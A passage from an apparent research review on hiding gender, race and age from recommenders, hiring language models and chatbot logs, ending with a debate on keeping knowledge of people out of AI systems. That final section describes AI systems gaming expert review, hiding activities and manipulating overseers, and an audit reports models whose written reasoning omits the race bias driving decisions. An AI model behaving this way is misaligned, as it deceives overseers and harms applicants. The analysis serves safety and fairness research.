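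Chen et al. and Feng et al. attacked only the embeddings. If $h$ were independent of gender, then by the data-processing inequality, recommendations computed from $h$ and the item vectors alone would be too, so men and women would receive the same mix of films. But Chen et al. also try to preserve each user's old top 20. If they succeed, and the old lists revealed gender, the new embeddings must still reveal it, because anyone who has the embeddings and the rest of the model can recompute the lists. So either the lists changed or the attackers missed gender information in the embeddings. The small loss in NDCG doesn't show which, because the test checks only where one held-out item per user appears in the list.

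Lists can also reveal more than $h$ does. Recommenders often leave out items the user has already seen, which makes the list depend directly on the user's history.

Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020) protected the recommendation lists in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*. The recommender is trained against an adversary that predicts private attributes from a user's rated items and new recommendations together, so it learns to choose relevant items that mislead the adversary. On a small MovieLens dataset with 943 users, they replaced 35 of each test user's rated films with recommended ones. An attacker's AUROC for gender was 0.604, compared with 0.766 without protection, and fell to 0.528 when 45 films were replaced. With 35 films, the share of recommendations that matched films the user had actually rated fell only from 15.6%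 to 15.2%.

This test favours the defence because the attacker had trained on unmodified histories and had never seen a list altered by the protected recommender. The score without protection is identical for 35, 40 and 45 films, which suggests that it comes from unmodified histories. Part of the drop may therefore come simply from replacing films, whichever recommender chose the new ones.

A cruder defence is to add random items to the list of recommendations. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) reports that this makes gender harder to infer from recommended films but also makes the recommendations worse. Shuffling the list helps slightly, so the order of the films also carries some information about gender.

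### Attributes left out of the defence

Protecting one attribute also did little to protect others in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. With 35 films, the attacker's AUROC for age was 0.705 without protection, 0.679 when the recommender was trained against an adversary for gender alone, and 0.540 when it was trained against gender, age and occupation together. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues measured attributes they had not removed, although MovieLens also records occupations.

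Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *LEGO* that removing attributes one after another can bring back those removed earlier. Their method instead makes a separate copy of the user embeddings for each attribute, removes that attribute from it, and takes a weighted average of the copies. A copy without gender may still contain age, and vice versa, so a poorly weighted average could contain both. LEGO therefore chooses the weights that minimise the estimated mutual information between the average and all the listed attributes. This does not protect unlisted attributes, a limit that Song and Shmatikov had already pointed out in their work on faces.

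## Race and gender in language models that screen job applicants

Unlike a film recommender, which has to infer gender from what people watch, a language model that screens job applicants usually reads a name and often a pronoun. Its representations therefore almost certainly contain information about race and gender. For applicants, the presence of this information matters less than whether the model uses it to choose whom to interview.

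A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a new vector for every token at each of its layers. Researchers call these vectors activations, and each is a representation $h$, as above. Four kinds of test help show whether the model uses an applicant's race or gender, or whether its activations only contain that information.

- A probe predicts race from $h$. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.
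- An audit gives the model the same résumé under different names. If the decisions differ, the name affected them. If they don't, the name may still matter with another prompt or other applicants.
- Steering adds a multiple of some direction to $h$. If the decisions change, that direction can influence them, but the differences that occur naturally may be too small to do so.
- An edit makes the component of $h$ along some direction the same for everyone. If a gap between groups closes, that component probably contributed to it. The attribute may still be recoverable from the rest of $h$.

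### Small gaps in simple tests, large ones in realistic tests

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, audited language models with 111 résumés of IT workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, then asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple version, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points on average in all four open models (those whose weights anyone can download).

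Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap grew from 1.9 to 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, had average gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Both persisted when the researchers deleted all phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

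Part of the change may be a ceiling effect. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test, so few were close enough to the threshold for a name to change the decision. With Meta's details, it accepted only 40%. If the model's scores follow a normal curve and it interviews everyone above a threshold, the interview rates with those details (33.9% for White and 45.5% for Black candidates) imply that Black candidates scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on average. At the simple test's acceptance rate, the same difference in scores would produce a gap of about 6 percentage points. The actual gap was 1.9 points, so the added details probably also made the model give more weight to race.

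The gap depended on the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. Gemini's average gap fell from 8.4 points to almost zero when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, but returned to about 7 points when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no acknowledgment of either in its written reasoning. In one example, the model recommended "Tamika Williams", citing her long experience and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing his military background and the résumé's format among its reasons.

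*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) repeated the audit on these résumés with seven models and an automated search for traits that affect decisions. It found race and gender gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. The study reported a trait only if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the trait changed the decision. It excluded race or gender for many other combinations of model and wording because the model cited the trait too often. The models' written reasoning therefore does sometimes mention race or gender, although the study also counted statements that a trait was *not* a factor as citations.

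### What alignment training changes

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then give them alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and accepted norms. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied how alignment training affects hiring decisions.

The study generated candidates for 177 occupations from American labour-market data. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each of 29 models made 70,800 forced choices between two candidates with different qualifications. A regression then estimated how much weight each model gave to each qualification and personal attribute.

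The clearest comparison uses ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair have the same architecture, but only one has had alignment training. The table shows the estimates as the share of choices that would go to the first of two otherwise identical candidates.

| Choice | Without alignment training | With alignment training | Growth of the effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 396% |
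| Black over White candidate | 50.5% | 52.4% | 413% |
| Disabled over non-disabled candidate | 49.1% | 47.8% | 152% |

In past field experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. The aligned models favored Black applicants over White ones, and their gap between disabled and non-disabled applicants was much smaller.

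The large percentages in the last column can mislead, because models without alignment training hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Alignment training also increased the weights on education, experience, grades and skills, by 235% to 352%. If the only change is that a model's choices become less random, all the weights in such a regression grow in proportion. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only a little weight and disability lost some. The small effects in the first column are therefore poor evidence that models disregard race before alignment training. The aligned models still produce larger differences between groups of applicants.

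Wang and colleagues also looked inside one model, Olmo-3-32B, by changing a single personal attribute in the prompt and measuring how far the resulting change in $h$ pointed towards choosing that candidate. This comes closer than a probe's accuracy to measuring whether the model uses the attribute, because it ignores any change that doesn't favour one answer over the other. At the last layer, alignment training had shifted this quantity by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates.

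The researchers suggest that disability fares worse because the alignment data cover it less. In Olmo-3's safety examples, content supporting equal standing was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, since the comparison involves only three attributes and one set of training data.

### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

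Because instructions not to discriminate were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. They used a separate set of artificial descriptions of hiring, credit and similar decisions to look for the direction in the activations that corresponds to race.

1. They ran the model on descriptions of White people and of Black people, and averaged the activations for each group over all tokens. Call the two averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
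2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescaled the whole vector to length 1. This gives the race direction $u$.
3. They computed the point halfway between the groups along this direction, $b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u)$.
4. While the model read a résumé, they set the component along $u$ to this midpoint, at every layer and for every token:

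$$h' = h - (h\cdot u - b)\,u$$

They did the same for gender, using descriptions of men and women.

An ordinary projection would set the component to zero instead. Suppose the component averages 52 in one group and 48 in the other. Setting it to the midpoint, 50, changes a typical activation by 2, while setting it to zero changes it by about 50. Both edits make the component identical for everyone, so they hide the same information at that layer. But zeroing can push the activations far outside the range later layers normally receive. In preliminary tests, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

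The next table gives the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the rate was higher for Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | After the edit | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
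| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9%, 79.8% |

The edit nearly closed the average gaps, although the race and gender directions came from quite different texts. Karvonen and Marks report that the average gap after the edit was always below 2.5 points. But gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. With one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit.

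The edit also changed how many candidates were accepted for interview. Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because acceptance rose for both groups, from 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates to about 67% of each. In Mistral the gap closed, almost entirely because the acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%. An employer who used the edit would need to check which candidates the model now accepts, as well as whether the groups' acceptance rates are equal.

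### Colleges as a proxy for race

Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on a proxy for race. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, using the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal a White one.

When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the other candidates by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. The edit therefore reduced the bias even when the proxy for race was a candidate's college, which had not been used to find the race direction.

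Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or a field of study. They take the success of the edit as their best evidence that the models were responding to race. A comparison with an edit along an unrelated direction would have strengthened this evidence, because their edit also changed Gemma-3 12B's decisions in ways unrelated to race.

### Whether an attacker could still recover race

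Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from influencing the model's decisions, and say that the model may keep its underlying concepts of both. They did not train an attacker to recover these attributes from the edited activations, so their results show much less about whether the attributes leak than about whether the model uses them.

Leakage is likely even to a linear attacker. *LEACE* proved that linear guarding requires the two groups to have the same average $h$, and the formulas above do not generally achieve this. Suppose that $h$ consists of two numbers, that the group averages differ by $(1,\,1)$, and that the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Step 2 divides the difference by the standard deviations, giving $(1,\,0.5)$, which rescales to $u = (0.894,\,0.447)$. The edit removes only the part of the difference along $u$, which is $(1.2,\,0.6)$, and leaves a difference of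 $(-0.2,\,0.4)$ that a linear attacker could use. LEACE avoids this problem by undoing its rescaling, though a nonlinear attacker might still succeed.

An edit can close a gap in decisions between groups while leaving the attribute fully recoverable. Let the representation $h$ contain a person's qualifications $q$ and two copies of their race, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each equal to $1$ or $-1$. If the model interviews people with a high value of $q + 0.5\,a_1$, setting $a_1$ to zero makes its decisions independent of race, provided that qualifications are also independent of race. An attacker can still read race from $a_2$, and the gap would return if another prompt led the model to decide by $q + 0.5\,a_2$, as might happen.

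In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) analyzed Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. They set to zero the features that had most influenced the model when it matched names to races. The model's tendency to associate professions with particular races, measured by how far its answers were from choosing each race equally often, fell by 34.2%. Its accuracy at identifying race from names fell by only 2.1%.

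The edited model could still identify a person's likely race when asked. The experiment supports the view that a model can recognise race without applying a stereotype, but success depended heavily on the choice of features. Removing only the features that two selection methods both picked could increase the racial skew by more than 95%. The tests also involved word associations rather than hiring decisions.

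### Differences inside the model that decisions do not show

If a model represents race but its decisions are equal across races, the unused information could still matter later. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for hidden differences of this kind in three small open models. They computed an "expertise direction" from sentences typical of experts and of novices, and measured how far $h$ pointed along it when users asked work-related questions and mentioned their gender, race or income. They also measured how difficult each answer's language was.

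Fuentes and Mueller report that the expertise score varied with users' gender and race, while the difficulty of the answers hardly did. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gave higher scores to users who described themselves as Black or Hispanic. The paper's conclusion is stronger than its evidence, because they also report, in the caption to these results, no significant differences by race or gender. Income affected both the scores and the answers, so its effect was not hidden.

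The hiring experiment, which used Karvonen and Marks's 111 résumés, has the same problem. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The main text describes differences in the internal scores, but according to an appendix, none are significant.

In this experiment, steering Gemma-2-2B by adding the expertise direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 24.8%. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting it lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, even though the candidates the model normally rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. A direction can therefore have a large effect under steering without explaining the model's ordinary decisions.

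Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) provide better evidence of a hidden difference in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, though they studied mortgage applications rather than job applications. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-typical names and 27.13% of the others. But the length of the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last.

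Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether this difference could affect decisions by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with White-associated names. When they added 40 times the difference in some of the middle layers, the model rejected nearly all of the applications. Steering approved applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names.

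A multiple of 40 is far outside the normal range. The natural difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so the added vector was about 40% as large as the activation. Adding differences between names within one racial group had much less effect, which suggests the result is not due to names in general. However, those differences were also smaller, so the same multiple added a smaller vector.

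Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing the instructions, or training the model a little more, could make its approvals differ by race. Because these changes don't artificially enlarge activations, they give stronger evidence than steering does that information unused in one setting can become relevant in another. Karvonen and Marks's audit shows the same under more ordinary conditions. Gemma-3 12B, the model that treated mortgage applicants almost equally, had a gap of 10.3 points between Black and White job applicants once the prompt described working at Meta.

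## Users' traits in chat logs after filtering

A company can clean the data before any model processes it, instead of cleaning a representation. Companies and researchers often do this with chat logs before sharing them, deleting names, contact details and statements such as "I am a 25-year-old woman" on the assumption that the remaining text reveals little about who wrote it. An attacker then works from the text and needs no access to $h$.

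### Guessing traits from filtered histories

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this assumption on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan whose age, gender and country they knew. They used an open language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to flag messages in which users described themselves, and kept only the users' unflagged messages. They then asked the same model, without giving it labelled examples, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket, first from the earliest 5% of the history, then from 10%, and so on.

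The table shows how often it was right.

| | Always guessing the largest group | First 5% | First 25% | First 50% | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43.1% | 58.6% | 75.1% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Gender | 65.9% | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Age (four brackets) | 40.1% | 43.4% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

Zaman and Garimella write that most of the signal for gender and country is present in the first 5% of a user's history. Measured by accuracy, this is true for gender, where the first 5% gives about two thirds of the eventual gain over guessing, but not for country, where it gives only about two fifths. They also report that the model needed just 5% of the typical user's history to reach a stable, correct answer on either trait, but this figure excludes users for whom it never reached one. Even 5% may not be a small amount of text, since users had written roughly a thousand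 messages each on average before filtering.

As a second baseline, the researchers trained a conventional classifier on word counts, writing style and topics. They compared it with the language model by weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly adds people to it. The language model scored much higher on country (0.86 against 0.52), higher on gender (0.76 against 0.64) and only slightly higher on age (0.51 against 0.48).

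The 76% accuracy for gender is also less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the users were men. The model classified 89% of the men and 50% of the women correctly, a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

### One model as filter and attacker

Zaman and Garimella used the same model to filter the logs and to guess the traits. If a stronger model had done the guessing, its success might only have shown that the filter missed things a better one would have caught. With the same model in both roles, the result shows that a company would still have leaked these traits even if it had filtered its logs with the attacker's own model.

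However, as a filter, the model looked for explicit statements in single messages. As an attacker, it read hundreds of messages together and had to name the most likely group. Questions about a Linux server and a cricket score don't disclose a user's group, but together they make some groups more likely than others.

Using one model doesn't rule out ordinary filtering mistakes either. If someone states their gender in 20 messages and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one, which may be all the attacker needs. The paper gives no error rate for the filter.

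The result for country is the least surprising because the filter's instructions cover age, gender, family role, religion and background, but not place of residence. A question about banks in Lagos could therefore have passed. The paper also gives inconsistent accounts of a separate program, which its introduction says removed place names but its methods section describes as a tool for auditing what users disclose. Gender is a fairer test because the filter's instructions cover it explicitly.

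The results also do not show how much the filter helped, because the researchers attacked only the filtered histories. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes a better procedure, which runs the same inference prompts on the original and the cleaned text and compares the results.

Filtering the chats would also leave other records of the same people untouched. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Gender was predicted with a weighted F1 of 0.88 from chats, 0.90 from Google searches and 0.86 from the videos people had watched. Always guessing "man" would have scored about 0.74. Religion was easier to predict from YouTube searches (0.83) than from chats (0.71), partly because people search for prayers and rituals.

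### Which cues survive

Some surviving cues are hard to remove without destroying the text. Most obviously, Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese. Other cues come from the model's own associations. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's written explanations and found four recurring associations: technical topics suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Western country, fluent English suggested the United States, and an interest in modern software suggested youth.

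The errors fit this account, which is useful evidence because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model labeled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It got the country wrong for about 200 people, and for 113 of them it answered the United States or Britain, where none of the users lived. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

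A model can confidently guess an author's traits from text that doesn't reveal them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 language models to infer the author's traits from 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a gender, race, class, location and level of education almost every time, whereas GPT-5 nearly always declined. The models that answered mostly guessed that the author was an educated, well-off white man living in a city. In a group that is two thirds male, an attacker who always guessed "male" would be right two thirds of the time without learning anything about any individual.

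Panda and colleagues count every answer other than "unknown" as a failure. This is a sensible rule for how a chatbot should behave, but the questions can still contain information about the user, because what people ask about varies between groups.

### Conversation topics as proxies

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversation topics vary with users' traits in PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people who had described themselves in a survey. Women talked more about recipes, travel and holiday planning, and men more about AI, sport and elections. Younger people asked more often about finding a job, and older people about climate change.

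The study mainly tested whether an earlier conversation changes the advice a model gives afterwards. The researchers took conversations from PRISM and a second collection and added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics. When the model was asked what starting salary to request for a given job, its recommendation could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged only $360.

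Conversation topic was the best predictor of the models' advice. The models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgeting or job hunting. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, recommendations for two people who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if the people belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. When the two people had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,494 and $1,508.

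A proxy can produce a difference between groups even when the model has inferred nothing about the user, including their age. For example, younger people received slightly lower salary recommendations, and Neplenbroek and colleagues trace this partly to those users' conversations about job hunting.

The evidence that topics explain the group differences is weaker than the evidence that they affect advice. When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of personal traits fell by about 14%, so most of it remained. But that figure is an average across both collections, and the researchers had supplied most of the opening questions in the second, so topic had little chance to act as a proxy for traits there. Topics are hard to filter from logs in any case, because deleting a topic means deleting the conversation.

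### Does a chatbot represent its user?

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the user's group from a single conversation. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, guessed gender correctly for 58.6% of the conversations, compared with 49.8% for always naming the most common gender. It beat that baseline on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on the activations of two smaller models, tested on people who were not in the training data, did better than guessing but still poorly, with F1 scores of around 0.7 at best when choosing between two equally large groups. Zaman and Garimella's attacker could probably infer more from whole histories because they are much longer.

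These scores are far below the 0.94 to 0.98 of the chatbot probes from the first section. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained those probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, to a conversation and took the activations at the last word. They concluded that the chatbot has an internal "user model", and built a dashboard that displays it during a chat.

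The language models GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations. The researchers had told them to play a user with a given trait and to make sure that the conversation reflected it. The trait was therefore likely to be visible in the wording, and *How High Is 0.6?* measured how visible it was.

### Floor and headroom

The paper defines three quantities. The *floor* is the score that a classifier reaches from simple features of the input, here counts of words and short letter sequences. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

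$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Only a probe that scores above the floor gives evidence that the model has inferred more than the simple features show. The true ceiling is unknown for these conversations, so the paper sets it to 1.

| Trait | Chance | Floor | Probe | Floor on the other model's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
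| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The probe's score of 0.94 for gender is 0.02 above the floor, about a quarter of the possible gain of 0.08, so it is weaker evidence of a user model than a comparison with chance suggests. Even this gain is uncertain, because it amounts to about ten of the 480 test conversations and the floor could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.89 and 0.94. Across that range, the probe's share of the possible gain falls from 45% to zero. For education, the probe scored slightly below the floor.

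The last column gives the word-count classifier's scores when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. The scores fell, so the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a woman or a pensioner. The lower scores leave more room for improvement, 0.24 for gender. Running the activation probes on the same split would be easy and more informative, but no such scores are available.

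High accuracy from word counts alone weakens the claim that the chatbot represents its user, but it doesn't make users' traits any more private. If word counts reveal gender, anyone who has the text can work it out.

### Other evidence for a user model

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that their probes only pick up the text, and replied that accuracy rises in deeper layers. But accuracy would rise even if the network only collected telling words. The probe uses only the activations at the last word, which is the same in every conversation. Before the first layer, these activations contain nothing about the user, and each layer can add information from earlier words.

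They also tested the dashboard with 19 volunteers. After six turns, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Using volunteers seems to avoid the problem of role-played users, but these volunteers were very similar. All of them had degrees, and 17 were between 18 and 34, while the "adult" category covers everyone from 18 to 64. Assuming the other two were also under 65, a dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right 86% of the time.

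Steering gives better evidence. When Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered them before the shift. Across 30 questions per trait, GPT-4 correctly matched pairs of answers to the two kinds of user 93% to 100% of the time. So the network has directions that change its answers as if the user were someone else. As with the hiring models, this doesn't show that the smaller differences between real conversations have the same effect.

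Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, try to predict what the model believes about its user, whether or not it is true. They obtain the labels by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on prompts that announced a trait scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts. When predicting the model's beliefs in natural conversations, the same probes scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72.

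This is a further reason not to generalise from role-played users, since a direction learned from obvious cues may miss what the model does in an ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence that the model keeps a standing representation of the user, because a model that has to choose an answer may infer the user's traits only when asked. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how they elicit them. They also don't report how well word counts would predict the same answers.

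### What would settle the matter

*How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the published scores neither establish nor rule out a user model, and that a proper test needs conversations whose wording does not give the trait away. The text must still contain some evidence of the trait, or no model could infer it. Word counts should therefore predict the trait poorly, while careful readers should predict it well. If word counts scored 0.55 and careful readers 0.85, a probe scoring 0.80 would recover more than 80% of the gap between them.

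One test is to change the clues between training and testing. Suppose the training conversations reveal people's ages through the music they grew up with, and the test conversations through historical events they remember from school. Word counts learned from the first set would be of little use on the second. A probe that still worked would show that the model had connected both kinds of clue with age. The paper reports a similar result for a different claim, that language models represent whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons performed at chance.

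For users' traits, the closest existing data are the real conversations with self-reported traits that Neplenbroek and colleagues used. But they compared their probes only with guessing, so nobody yet knows how much of the probes' modest scores word counts would explain.

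## Can knowledge of people be kept out of AI systems trained on human data?

The experiments described so far tried to hide one or a few traits of particular people, such as a job applicant's race or a chatbot user's age. Some AI safety researchers would like highly capable AI systems to know little about people in general. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for this in 2019 in *Thoughts on Human Models*.

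An AI system's knowledge of people is sometimes called a "human model". It can include what people would want after careful reflection, and also the procedures they use to judge an outcome, such as whether a plan looks good to them. A system that learns from human approval learns about these procedures, which can produce wrong judgments.

### The case for AI without human models

Their main argument is about checking an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and experts examine the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about the experts, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what experts find convincing, it may have found a bad design that they will approve.

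Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good, and that experts approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 90% of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns which flaws experts overlook and gets 80% of its bad designs approved, only 54% of the approved designs are good. Expert approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the experts are as careful as before.

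Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models would not fully solve this problem. Developers who reject a bad design and then change the system may eventually arrive at a version whose flaws they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout the system's own search for designs.

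They also worry about programming mistakes. A bug that gives a system the wrong goal would probably do less harm if the goal concerned abstract puzzles than if it concerned human preferences. In the extreme case, a reversed sign would make the system pursue the opposite of what people want. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activities or exploit people's mistakes. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and that a system that models people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own.

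Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties. Human preferences are the most convenient source of information about what a useful system should do. Without them, developers have to write down the task, and written specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Tasks, even abstract puzzles, also reveal something about the people who set them. Finally, systems that model people may perform better. They therefore call for more research on AI without human models but do not claim that all AI should be built this way.

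### Shah's reply about oversight

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, objected that avoiding human models would also rule out useful human oversight. Overseers can judge only a system's results, or also the reasoning behind them. Judging the reasoning could make a system much safer, because overseers might catch a dangerous plan before the system carries it out. But a system that learns from such judgments will also learn about the people who make them.

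Shah thinks the task usually matters more than the source of the feedback. A marketing system has to understand people however its developers train it, while a physics system does not. He came to accept Garrabrant's point that feedback on reasoning would give a physics system far more information about people than feedback on results. He still considered the approach with oversight more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He also doubted that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people, since one that pursued goals and sought more resources could quickly learn about the people in its way.

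Garrabrant later defended the idea by arguing that inspectors might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about people at all. He is much less hopeful that they could tell whether a system that models people is using its knowledge to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would then be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. However, such inspectors would use something like a probe, and in several of the earlier experiments one probe missed an attribute that another recovered easily.

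### The argument from leakage

The experiments on removal suggest an argument against the whole idea, at least for systems that learn from human data:

1. Training on human data makes a system encode personal attributes.
2. Removal methods leave these attributes recoverable.
3. A system can use whatever an attacker can recover from its representations.
4. Therefore, nobody can keep knowledge of people out of a system trained on human data.

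There is strong evidence that AI systems encode personal attributes. The face and X-ray networks and the recommenders all encoded them. But how much a system encodes depends on its data, and chess games reveal less about people than conversations do.

Most methods for removing a personal attribute leave it recoverable, but some come close to preventing this. In film recommenders, matching the distributions of whole groups brought most attackers close to chance, and the best nonlinear methods did nearly as well on biographies. All of these methods required someone to specify the attribute in advance and label people with it.

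A human model could be harder to remove than such an attribute. It may include what people find funny, when they get suspicious and which arguments they fall for, and nobody can list all of this, let alone label it. Removal methods also need a contrast between groups. The classifiers trained only on White faces had no such contrast, and neither does an ordinary training collection, because every text in it comes from a person or from a model that learned from people.

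The same difference also weakens the analogy. Gender is a fact about the person behind one input, and the experiments looked for it in the representation $h$ of that input. But much of a human model consists of general rules, which a network can store in its weights and apply to everyone. A chatbot could have learned that people trust confident answers even if $h$ revealed nothing about the current user. Success or failure at removing gender from $h$ is therefore only indirect evidence about human models.

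Recovering an attribute from $h$ also doesn't establish that the network uses it, as the hiring models showed. But the network's later layers are themselves classifiers that receive $h$, and they can recover the attribute as an attacker would if it improves their predictions.

A short calculation shows when it helps. Let $e$ be the error that a network's prediction still has, and let $r$ be a signal that later layers could compute from $h$. If they add $v$ times this signal to the prediction, the mean squared error becomes

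$$\mathbb{E}(e-vr)^2=\mathbb{E}e^2-2v\,\mathbb{E}(er)+v^2\,\mathbb{E}r^2$$

If $\mathbb{E}(er)$ is not zero, meaning the signal is correlated with the remaining error, this is lower than before for some value of $v$. Suppose that a network predicts how users will rate flattering answers. Half of the users ($r=1$) rate them 0.4 points above average, and the other half ($r=-1$) rate them 0.4 points below. Using $r$ reduces the network's error from 0.4 to zero on every prediction. If both groups gave the same ratings, training would not favor using $r$.

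Something similar may have happened with the biographies, where refitting the profession classifier after erasure undid much of the gain in fairness. Language models also use signs of identity in practice. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that markers of race, gender and age in users' writing consistently changed models' answers about medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries.

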